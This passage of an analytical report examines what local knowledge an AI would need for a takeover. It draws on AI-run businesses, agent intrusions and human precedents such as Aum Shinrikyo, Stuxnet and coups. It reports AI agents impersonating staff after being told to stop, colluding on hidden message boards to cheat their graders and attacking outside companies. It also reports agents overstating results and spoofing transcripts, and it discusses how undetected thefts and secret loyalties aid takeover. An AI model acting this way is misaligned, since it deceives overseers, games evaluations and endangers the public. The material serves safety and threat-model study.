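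The full cost of the shop is probably higher than the more favourable figure. Rent is $7,500 a month, or $37,500 for five months. Rent and the AI's fees, minus the takings, would leave $62,500 of the budget before Luna had paid for any wages or stock. Andon Labs is presumably paying some of these costs separately.

Luna, an AI store manager, charged $48 for a history book that normally sells for $25. It approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop without staff and forced the shop to close. It also let 27 late arrivals pass without a warning. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten an attendance policy it wrote itself, a failure that more knowledge about San Francisco would not have prevented. Months passed before Andon Labs stepped in, and Luna then dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts.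 Andon Labs also had to intervene several times over labour law, which Luna tended to overlook unless the staff raised it.

#### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has an AI manager called Mona. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of the first weeks. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so it bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed its odder purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

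Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reported in May 2026 that the AI-run café in Stockholm had made over $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of its budget left. Sales were poor in November. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (2026) found that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that the AI's fees often matched or exceeded the day's revenue.

One of Mona's decisions had made this worse. According to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), Mona noticed in the summer that the café was throwing away unsold pastries and stopped ordering fresh food altogether. By November the only thing to eat was a chocolate ball in a plastic wrapper. Office workers and families came in at lunchtime, found no food and left.

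Mona's records showed the wasted pastries but not the customers who left without buying anything. The barista saw those customers every day and so had what Hayek would call local knowledge. The mistake lasted for months even though everyone in the café could see it. An agent can't use sales data to learn customers' tastes for products it has stopped selling, although the AutoVend experiment treated tastes as learnable from such data.

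Mona's guess about officials was shrewder. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona wrote to the alcohol licensing office under the names of Andon Labs employees because it expected officials to answer a person faster. People caught this and told it to stop, but it did it again under another colleague's name. This was a very small step towards influence, and it needed only a general idea of how officials behave.

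Retail is a hard way for an AI to make money, and plenty of cafés with human managers fail too. An AI that sold software or committed fraud wouldn't need to know about stoves or lunchtime customers. Still, at the real shop in San Francisco, the AI's fees equalled the shop's revenue, whereas in the simulations they were a small fraction of the profit. An escaped AI running either of the real businesses couldn't have paid for both its computing and the rent.

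### Spies who used Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes deliberate intrusions, which the company attributes to a group backed by the Chinese state. The operators chose the targets and approved the most important moves. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, from the first survey of a target to preparing the stolen data, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). The campaign targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025) notes that it succeeded at only a small number of them.

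The campaign resembles the search for badly guarded computers at the compute stage, where a low success rate is enough. Claude could learn the layout of each target's systems by examining them, so this knowledge scores 1. The people behind the campaign supplied the knowledge of which secrets their government would want. They also supplied knowledge about a second opponent, Anthropic, because Claude would keep working for them only if they misled it about what it was doing.

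Claude sometimes overstated what it had found. It reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as a secret discovery. The operators had to check its results, which slowed them down. An AI working alone would soon notice a failed login, but it might not notice a wrong conclusion about how a government would react until after acting on it. Overstating its findings would therefore set the AI back much more in the later stages of a takeover.

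Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and made it public on 13 November. It was well placed to notice because the model used for the spying ran on a service it controlled. Nobody would have been able to monitor a stolen copy running on rented processors in the same way.

### Agents that left their tests

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, some of them attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest independent account. Two of the three investigators work at METR and the other at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, and they spent six days at OpenAI examining the evidence. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages on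 an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

Much of the agents' traffic on the board was about how to trick the program that scored their answers, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke into another company mainly to understand that program. In this report's terms, they were looking for adversary-specific knowledge that they lacked about their examiner.

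This is the closest real case to the early scenario steps that score 3, where an AI has to get past the company that built it. But a scoring program can't react as a developer's staff can. Anyone who can read the program can learn how it works, so the knowledge the agents were looking for would score only 1. The agents showed much less understanding of the people around them. They attacked a company that kept logs, and Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions. Wijk and colleagues rate the agents' judgement and reliability as significantly worse than human researchers'.

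Even so, OpenAI was not the first to notice the attack. The agents were active in Hugging Face's systems for four and a half days. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. Redwood Research adds that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using such boards in training since May. The agents therefore had at least five weeks to practise working together before the attack began. Redwood Research also says that the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. The earlier use of the boards and the continued compromise both fell outside the investigation, which looked almost entirely at data from 7 to 13 July.

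The records were unreliable too. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. A developer that searches its logs for earlier misbehaviour can't assume they show what its agents did.

One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last. People had something to react to because the agents attacked an outside company, which had good reason to publicise the attack. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's systems, people might well have taken longer to find out.

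According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. One model made a malicious software package that ran on 15 computers. These intrusions are again closest to the compute stage. They required facts about the targets' systems, which the agents could find for themselves, and the misconfiguration gave the agents access to real targets.

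In a series of 122 runs by the UK AI Security Institute, another agent produced malicious code for a real software project, but the project's maintainer rejected it. Maintainers have usually read thousands of contributions and have a feel for what belongs in the code. The agent would have had to satisfy or imitate this tacit knowledge. One person's habit of checking was enough to stop the attempt on this project, but the setback was small because there are many software projects and their maintainers differ in how carefully they read.

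On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got past the controls on an Australian website for statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI didn't find out until August, at least six weeks later. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reports that the agent accessed files that weren't public, but that there was no sign of patient records among them. The step would score 1, because an agent can find out what a website holds by exploring it.

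### Attacks in the autumn of 2026

Over the following months, more companies reported intrusions by AI agents, several of which were apparently working for criminals or other outsiders. In September, Spain's data protection agency was investigating a breach in which an agent had allegedly logged in to a system, found a weakness and accessed personal data. This was the agency's first report of a breach by an AI agent (Townsend, 2026, *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*).

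AI companies were among the targets. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi 2026) describes a reported intrusion that took agents less than 12 hours. An AI that wanted to steal a model would have to get much further than business systems. But these agents started outside, while in the scenarios the AI can easily learn about the developer's systems mainly because it starts inside. Two days after that report, the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis said that an outsider had used AI agents to reach some of its internal systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chainalysis Warns Customers After “Offensive Agentic” Security Incident* lists names, email addresses and job roles among the data taken. Such data can help an attacker decide whom to approach next, so one intrusion can supply some of the local knowledge for another.

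Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data* (2026) relays an unverified account from November of a much faster attack. David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, told CNN that more than 30 types of agent stole data from one of his customers and locked the company's files within 14 minutes. He said the company noticed about four and a half hours later, when its systems began to fail. If he is right, agents can finish an attack long before any human defender reacts, so they don't need to know how the security team will respond. The AI in Yudkowsky's week likewise acts too fast to need to predict anyone's resistance.

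In December, the AI search company Perplexity blocked an autonomous agent that was trying to get login details for Amazon's cloud computing service. This did not stop the campaign, because other companies were easier to enter. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports that related attacks obtained such details at two of them. An AI could use stolen cloud accounts to run copies of itself at somebody else's expense, so these attacks closely resemble the stage of the takeover scenarios in which an AI acquires computing power.

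### How long people took to notice

The table gives separate dates for when someone discovered each event and when the public learned of it. A dash means the accounts above do not give that date.

| Case | Event | Discovery | Delay to discovery | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudius claims to be a person | 31 March to 1 April 2025 | At once, by people dealing with it | Under a day | June 2025 |
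| Espionage with Claude | – | Mid-September 2025, by Anthropic | – | 13 November 2025 |
| Luna forgets its attendance policy | After April 2026 | By August 2026, by Andon Labs | Months | August 2026 |
| Claude models breach three organisations | From April 2026 | – | – | 30 July 2026 |
| Unauthorised message boards at OpenAI | From May 2026 | – | – | August 2026 |
| Medicare statistics website | 18 June 2026 | August 2026, by OpenAI | 6 to 11 weeks | September 2026 |
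| Attack on Hugging Face | July 2026, for 4.5 days | By 16 July, by Hugging Face | Days at most | 16 July 2026 |
| The same attack, traced to its source | July 2026, for 4.5 days | 20 July, by OpenAI | More than a week | After 20 July 2026 |
| Unnamed company (unverified) | November 2026 | The same day, by its staff | About 4.5 hours | November 2026 |

People discovered an agent's actions fastest when those actions caused them a problem. Customers wanted to know who was delivering their orders, and staff at the unnamed company noticed an outage. The statistics website presumably kept working normally, so nobody had a reason to investigate. An AI quietly gathering money or processors would therefore do better with thefts that don't disrupt anything.

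AI agents mostly failed at running legitimate businesses. They misjudged customers and staff, who could see the mistakes even when the agents couldn't. They succeeded more often at breaking into computer systems, and some intrusions went undetected for weeks. The intrusions mainly required facts about those systems, which an agent can collect without asking anyone. This is consistent with the concern behind the late-knowledge claim.

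Deceiving the developer is the exception to that claim, but the incidents at OpenAI make this exception less reassuring. Agents there used unauthorised boards for weeks, and an outside company detected their attack before OpenAI traced it. The agents didn't have a good understanding of how OpenAI would react, which is hard to gain. They seem to have got as far as they did largely because OpenAI wasn't watching closely enough for that knowledge to matter. Developers now know about this type of failure, so a repeat could well be harder.

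Larger collections of incidents contain more information about how incidents were disclosed than about how they were discovered. The security company Manifold Security has compiled 59 public cases, between July 2025 and September 2026, in which agents did harm that their operators hadn't intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports a median of 70 days from an agent's first action to the company's disclosure. That figure includes both the time before anyone knew and the time between someone finding out and the public being told. In the espionage case, the second period alone lasted about two months. Only 24 per cent of the disclosures, about 14 of the 59, fully explained the root cause, so readers usually can't tell what knowledge the agent had or lacked.

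METR has listed 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results. The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data. Investigators could then test whether an agent needed a certain fact by giving it the same task with and without that fact and seeing whether it still succeeded.

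None of these lists can include an incident that nobody has noticed, so they make the delay between an incident and its disclosure look shorter than it is. Manifold's ledger ran to 30 October 2026 and could include an incident that began on 1 September only if the company disclosed it within 59 days. The table above has the same limitation. An agent that entered a system in June 2026 and did nothing to alert the system's owner might still be there.

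## Human precedents and expert studies of the last stages

No AI has run an industry without people or seized a state, but people have attempted similar things. A cult tried to make weapons that could kill thousands, governments built atomic bombs and sabotaged a factory abroad, and military officers overthrew their rulers. These cases show how much practice people need to carry out the last stages of a takeover. Researchers have also analysed how an AI might get through those stages, and officials have acted out the crisis in games.

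### A cult with money and scientists

Aum Shinrikyo grew out of a yoga studio that opened in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. It had about 4,000 members in 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995, when it attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin. In *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), Danzig, Sageman and colleagues reconstructed the group's weapons programmes from interviews and correspondence with former leaders. Bleek, who contributed to that research at an early stage, summarises it in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

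The cult had little trouble raising money or finding recruits. It controlled about two dozen properties in Japan, opened offices in three other countries and bought rifles and a military helicopter from the former Soviet Union. It did much worse with the wider public. In 1990 it spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won very few votes. Bleek thinks this defeat made the group want to start the apocalypse, which it had previously expected to survive.

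Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons programme failed completely, although it had millions of dollars and educated staff. Its head had studied agricultural and veterinary medicine and then virology, but had little practice with bacteria. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig said at the launch of the 2011 report that making biological weapons takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. The cult's record fits this, since its sarin killed people on several occasions and its biological attacks apparently harmed nobody. But Bleek blames the cult's bungling as much as the difficulty of the task, so a more careful group might have got further.

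Ordinary members staffed the production sites, often without knowing what they were making. This is a real case of people working on a plan they didn't understand, which Timothy B. Lee doubted an AI could get people to do. The biological programme failed despite their help.

#### Failures that nobody noticed

People worry about the late-knowledge claim because an AI's mistakes might come too late to serve as a warning. Aum's mistakes began five years before the subway attack, and still nobody recognised the danger from them. In 1990 the cult carried out biological attacks near two American naval bases, an airport and the Japanese parliament, but nobody fell ill and the authorities didn't notice. In 1993 neighbours complained of a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings. The police took samples, but no laboratory tested them until after the subway attack.

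The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994, but even this successful attack didn't expose it. The police at first suspected a local man.

This weakens the assumption that an attacker always gets only one attempt. Unlike an open attack, a covert attack that harms nobody may go unnoticed, because it leaves no victims to report it. As long as nobody notices the failures, the attacker can keep trying until it runs out of money or patience. Its greatest risk is partial success, such as a disease that makes enough people ill to start an investigation but too few to stop one. Sable and U3 would face the same risk, whereas a pathogen that did nothing might only delay them.

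The cult also learned very little from its failed attacks, because its leaders could see that nobody had fallen ill but not which of many possible faults was to blame. Bleek thinks any one of several faults would have been enough to defeat the attacks. The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, concluded that the United States had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to lure groups like his into wasting their time. An AI would probably run more checks before it acted, because textbooks on experimental method recommend them.

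The cult also misread the police. In autumn 1990 they arrested three of its leaders for buying land fraudulently, without knowing that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant there. Members thought the arrests meant a raid was coming, so they dismantled their chemical and biological facilities, and they didn't resume serious biological work until 1992. Because the cult lacked adversary-specific knowledge, a routine fraud case delayed its programme by more than a year. Bleek concludes that firm action against small offences can prevent larger ones, even when the police don't know what they are interrupting.

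One very strange cult can't show how often this happens. Bleek counts only two known attempts by non-state groups to make such weapons and spread them through the air. The true number could be higher, since failures that nobody noticed wouldn't be counted.

### The bomb that looked easy

The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb in the Second World War, made the opposite mistake to Aum's. They understood the science extremely well and thought it was most of what they needed. They expected to struggle to produce enough plutonium or enriched uranium, but not to have much trouble turning it into a bomb. Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because its work would be too easy. The Independent recounts that the laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working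 on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, used the history of nuclear weapons programmes and designers' recollections to argue that bomb design depends on knowledge embodied in people. They concluded that if design work stopped and the designers retired without training successors, the world would, in a qualified sense, have uninvented nuclear weapons. Anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent part of the work as well as read about it.

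One objection to MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument is that the first nuclear weapon designers had no predecessors to learn from, yet finished in about three years. Another group can also develop the same tacit knowledge from scratch. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that reinvention is possible, though slower than copying. But the objection still limits what their argument can prove about an AI, which may be able to wait a few years.

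A further doubt comes from a 1960s experiment in which the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from published sources. They took less than three years, and specialists judged the design credible. Designing a bomb may therefore need mainly general written knowledge. But nobody built the device, so the experiment did not test the workshop stage, which had surprised the Los Alamos physicists.

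The first nuclear tests by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all worked, so a large step can succeed at the first attempt. The designers achieved this by testing the parts many times before they tested the whole, which broke a one-shot step into repeatable ones. They could do so because they had their own sites, years of time and a government that protected them. The AI in Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario has a week and uses someone else's laboratory, so it would find this much harder to imitate than Sable would.

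Spinardi himself later qualified the argument. *Nuclear Weapons Experts* (Spinardi, 1998) observes that the content and importance of tacit knowledge are always open to dispute, and that people's positions tend to follow their interests. For example, a weapons laboratory that wants funding has a reason to say that its designers' skills will vanish without regular work. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis), published in a CIA journal, treats the importance of tacit knowledge as an open question. Its incomplete list of what a country needs to build a nuclear weapon includes nuclear material, several kinds of specialist, computing power, money, a test site and institutions that can manage a huge construction project. A shortage of any of these could explain a failure that observers attribute to missing skill.

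A state could also get around the problem by hiring someone who has done the work before, which would lower the score from 3 to 2. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* asks where aspiring nuclear states would get their workforce if they weren't recruiting unemployed Soviet scientists. An AI could try hiring too, but weapons designers are among the few people whose new employers an intelligence agency may check.

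The idea of uninvention applies most directly to what happens after a takeover. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie 2023) describes a nuclear weapons complex as a network of materials, skills, meanings and institutions that a state could deliberately unravel. An AI that killed most people would unravel thousands of such networks at once, including those that make its chips and repair its power stations, and would have to reinvent whatever it hadn't already learned. U3 faces this difficulty in its bases, and Sable keeps its workers alive to avoid it.

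### Learning about one factory

Stuxnet shows how much an attacker may have to learn about a single target. Security researchers discovered this computer worm in 2010, after it had damaged centrifuges used to enrich uranium at Iran's Natanz plant. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have made it, though neither has officially admitted this.

The Stuxnet worm reached many thousands of computers but did nothing harmful on almost all of them, because it acted only where it found industrial controllers arranged as they were at Natanz. There it could make the centrifuges run wrongly while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Its makers had to know which equipment the plant used, how the engineers had connected it, how the centrifuges would respond to rough treatment and which readings the staff would check.

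In 2012 the journalist David Sanger, citing unnamed officials, described in the *New York Times* how the attackers had learned this. An earlier program had mapped the plant's control systems and sent the map back. The attackers then tested the worm on centrifuges of the same kind, some of which Libya had surrendered when it gave up its own nuclear programme.

The layout of the plant would score 1, because a program on the inside could look it up. How the machines break scores 3, but the attackers could learn that at home by testing replicas as often as they liked, without alerting Iran. The replicas were useful only because spying had shown the attackers what to copy. An AI with factories or good simulators could do something similar with machinery, but it couldn't build a replica of a government cabinet or a general staff.

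Even with this preparation, the damage was limited. Outside analysts estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges, and enrichment continued. According to Sanger, Iranian engineers at first blamed bad parts or their own mistakes. This confusion helped the attackers in the same way that silence had helped Aum. The worm then spread beyond the plant, which led to its discovery.

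Two wealthy governments spent years on one plant and slowed it down for a while. An AI that wanted to disable a country's power supply would have to learn about hundreds of plants. It could study them in parallel, and many would use the same few makes of controller, so the work wouldn't grow in proportion to the number of plants. But plants of the same make still differ in wiring, operating practices and staff, and a worm written for one may do nothing at another.

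### Knowing who will obey

A plan to seize a state depends more on people than on machines. Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État*, a handbook first published in 1968, explains that plotters take over a small but critical part of the state and use it to cut the government off from the rest. They can do this without defeating the army, but they have to know which units could reach the capital in time, who commands each one and whether he will act.

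Coup plotters can't openly ask officers whether they would support them. If they have to approach 20 officers, and each has a 3 per cent chance of reporting them, the chance that nobody does is only about 54 per cent. Each conversation gives the plotters local knowledge but also puts the whole plan at risk, so they can repeat their recruitment attempts much less freely than people recruiting for a fraud.

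In *Seizing Power* (2014), which draws on interviews about coup attempts in Ghana, Naunihal Singh argues that officers mostly want to avoid bloodshed among soldiers and to end up on the winning side, so each tries to guess what the others will do. Plotters therefore benefit from seizing a broadcasting station early, because whoever controls it can announce that the coup has already succeeded.

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a simple model that shows how sensitive such situations are. If one of ten commanders will join a coup without any encouragement, another will join once he sees one other join, a third once he sees two, and so on up to nine, then the first brings in the second, those two bring in the third, and soon all ten have joined. But if the second commander waits for two others instead of one, nobody follows the first, and the coup fails with a single supporter.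 Somebody who knew nine of the ten men perfectly could therefore still predict the wrong result.

Access to files isn't enough to predict whether officers will obey an order. In August 1991 the Soviet KGB chief, defence minister and interior minister took part in a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev. They presumably had better information about Soviet officers than any outsider. The coup collapsed within three days, after military and security units failed to storm the Russian parliament building. The officers may not have known what they would do until the order came.

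#### Soldiers that don't have to choose

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that AI could remove plotters' need to win over soldiers by replacing them with obedient machines. Plotters wouldn't have to replace the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening. The paper is mainly about human plotters, such as a head of state or the chief executive of an AI company, and about AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as strategy and hacking.

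Forethought describes several ways to get such an army. The military might buy systems that put a leader's orders above the law. A developer might build in a secret loyalty that stays hidden until someone triggers it. An attacker might hack machines already in service, or build new ones in secret.

In all of these, the plotter has to predict how a program will behave instead of how a colonel will. A general could test a military AI on ten thousand simulated orders and see which ones it refuses, which nobody can do with a colonel. The knowledge that scores 3 in a human army might then score 1. An AI that was itself running the machines would have even less to find out, though copies of one system don't always agree.

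A secret loyalty still has to survive testing by the developer, auditors and the military buyer, all of whom may be looking for it. Forethought thinks the crucial time to prevent one may come long before the armed forces are involved, because compromised systems inside an AI company could pass the loyalty on to their successors. The step that needs the most adversary-specific knowledge would therefore take place at the developer, well before the night of the coup. This matches the eight scenarios, where the early steps that score 3 mostly consist of deceiving the developer.

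Forethought also gives an example in which human officers remain but most use the same AI adviser. Plotters hack it to tell them all at once that the coup has broad support. In Granovetter's model, this is like telling each of the ten commanders that the other nine have joined. If they believe it, they all join, and the plotters no longer need to know who was waiting for whom. The trick works only if officers trust the adviser and nobody calls a colleague to check. If officers used several advisers from different companies, the plotters would have to compromise all of them or learn how officers would react to conflicting advice.

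Forethought suggests that orders to large groups of autonomous weapons should pass through several officers or need several people's approval, so that no one person controls enough of the weapons for a coup. These safeguards would deliberately restore the need for a plotter, whether AI or human, to predict what those people would do.

Machines loyal to a person could also serve an AI. Forethought notes that somebody might stage a coup with AI systems without realising that they only pretend to share his aims, and that the systems might later take power. In that case the plotter would have supplied the judgement about people, and the AI would end up with the power he seized.

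### What copies, speed and reading would change

An advanced AI would have advantages that none of these groups had. Forethought estimates that AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030, if the systems needed no more computation than a human brain. Each copy might do a month's or a year's thinking in a day. The copies would also have read far more than any scientist in Aum or at Los Alamos.

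| Case | What an AI's advantages would improve | What they would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Aum's biological weapons | Choice of method, checks before each attempt | Handling living material, working out why a silent attempt failed |
| Atomic bombs | Theory, design, calculation | Making and testing parts, finding protected sites |
| Stuxnet | Writing the program, studying many plants at once | Getting inside each plant, testing on real machines |
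| Coups | Comparing files on thousands of officers | How each officer behaves on the night |

Speed helps only with the part of a project that consists of thinking. If a share *w* of the time goes on waiting for experiments, deliveries and people, and the AI does everything else *s* times as fast, then the whole project speeds up by

1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*) / *s*)

The table applies this to an AI that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person.

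| Share of time spent waiting | Speed-up of the whole project |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9 times |
| 50% | 2.0 times |
| 90% | 1.1 times |

Better design could also reduce the number of experiments, as Bostrom hopes, and copies of the AI could run them in parallel. This would help a great deal with a problem like Aum's, since Aum already had the buildings and the people but lacked anyone who could recognise good laboratory work. But running a hundred experiments at once takes a hundred benches, which somebody has to own and staff.

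It is uncertain whether an AI would also lack this practical experience. It might hire a practised microbiologist, which Aum failed to do, or gain experience through robots. RAND, an American policy research organisation, warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from giving hostile AI systems a body. An AI that controlled those robots would quickly gain more physical practice than any person, though mostly in the warehouses and homes where the robots work. It would also have to keep them doing their ordinary jobs while it learned.

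A deployed AI may hold more conversations in a day than the coup plotters Luttwak describes held in their lives, and this should make it very good at reading people in ordinary circumstances. But coups are rare, and Forethought cites a count of just over 200 successful ones between 1950 and 2010. Even if historians had recorded every conversation in all of them, that would be a small sample for predicting how a particular garrison would act, and an AI could add to it only by taking part in another coup.

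### Three routes to extinction

RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the study, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively a threat to human survival. They tried to disprove it by examining whether an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, pathogens or changes to the climate. They did not consider whether an AI would want to.

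Vermeer's team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. More than 12,000 warheads would kill an enormous number of people, but probably not everyone, because people live in too many places. An engineered pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave over 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. To cause extinction this way, the AI would therefore have to hunt down communities that had isolated themselves. The team could neither show that this was likely nor rule it out.

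The climate route came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary global warming wouldn't be enough, but some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries. A few hundred million tonnes could make the Earth uninhabitable. Factories can already make these gases, so the chemistry would score 2 at most. Hiding production on that scale from inspectors for years would score 3. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's caveat that "it is unclear how AI might be instrumental" in this route.

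The study lists four things that an AI would need on any of the routes. Most of them require situated knowledge.

| What the AI would need | Situated knowledge it involves | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The aim of causing extinction | None | 0 |
| Links to key physical systems | How particular plants and networks are set up and guarded | 1 if people connect it, 3 if it has to break in |
| The ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection | How officials, workers and inspectors will react | 3 |
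| The ability to keep going without people to maintain it | How to run and repair power stations, data centres and factories alone | 3 |

The last requirement applies only to the end of a takeover. An AI that released a lethal pathogen too early would kill the people who keep its electricity on, leaving nobody to complete the takeover. According to the study, the infrastructure on which AI now depends would probably then shut down. This supports the order of events in the Sable story and in *AI 2027*, where the AIs wait until machines can do those people's work.

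The list is unordered, and its requirements are stricter than those for a takeover. To take over, an AI only has to reach a position from which people can't dislodge it, and most of humanity could survive that. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that once people have lost control they will probably not regain it, so an AI could take as long as it liked to kill them. It adds that historical genocides show how much killing a ruler can organise with simple technology.

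This is a fair reply to the part of the study about isolated survivors. An AI that ruled the world could take as long as it needed to find them and try again after each failure, so a step that scores 3 would be much less of an obstacle. But the reply doesn't cover how the AI would gain control, and the study's requirements for deceiving people and reaching physical systems apply to that stage too.

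### What games can show

About 25 tabletop exercises helped shape *AI 2027*. In a tabletop exercise, people play officials, company leaders or others in a crisis and decide how to respond as it unfolds. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four runs of a RAND game of this type. They think such a game can show how the parts of a problem affect one another when nobody yet knows which parts matter. A game doesn't estimate how likely the problem is.

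RAND's game took two hours. Each run had 11 to 14 players, several of whom had held senior posts in the American government. They acted as members of the National Security Council after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first they didn't know who was responsible. A week later in the game, they learned that AI agents beyond anyone's control had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories.

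The players' choices depended mostly on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to move forces to deter it elsewhere. If an AI had escaped human control, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks. They thought they couldn't do both. An AI could easily get this adversary-specific knowledge, because anyone can read in a published report that confusion about the culprit would slow Washington down. The AI couldn't learn from the report what a particular president would decide, and players in the same room disagreed.

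The defenders in the game also knew little about their own side. They wanted to switch off the most dangerous machines and protect the most vulnerable infrastructure, but they didn't know which those were or whether a targeted shutdown was possible, so they used the government's general list of critical sectors. Local knowledge of pumps, switches and manual backups was scattered among private companies, much as Hayek would have expected. An AI's lack of such knowledge protects people less if the people in charge lack it too.

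The organisers decided in advance that the AI would spread successfully, so the game is not evidence that an AI could do so. The same caution applies to the exercises behind *AI 2027*. They may have made its committee votes and diplomatic manoeuvres more realistic, because people can draw on experience when they play a minister or a chief executive. But nobody has experience of being a superintelligence. If a game's AI builds a robot factory in six months, that timescale is an assumption made by the players or organisers. A player who has worked in a factory may object to it, but without such a player, probably nobody will question it.

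Expert surveys could fill this gap by asking about one step at a time. The better-known ones ask about the overall outcome or, like the survey that Clarke and Martin cite, ask researchers to divide the probability of catastrophe among whole scenarios. Scientific American mentions forecasts of between 0 and 10 per cent for extinction through AI by 2100, and Vermeer's team doubted that such numbers help anyone make policy. An estimate of the overall outcome doesn't show whether a forecaster expects an AI to fail at laboratory work or at influencing a government.

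Forecasts of single steps could easily be wrong too. Specialists and skilled forecasters greatly overestimated how many beginners in the laboratory trial would finish the core tasks. A survey of takeover steps would probably do better if each question went to people with practical experience of that step, such as plant managers, fraud investigators and retired officers. Smith and colleagues recruited their players from government, RAND, universities and think tanks, and did not include the engineers who would have known which pumps to switch off.
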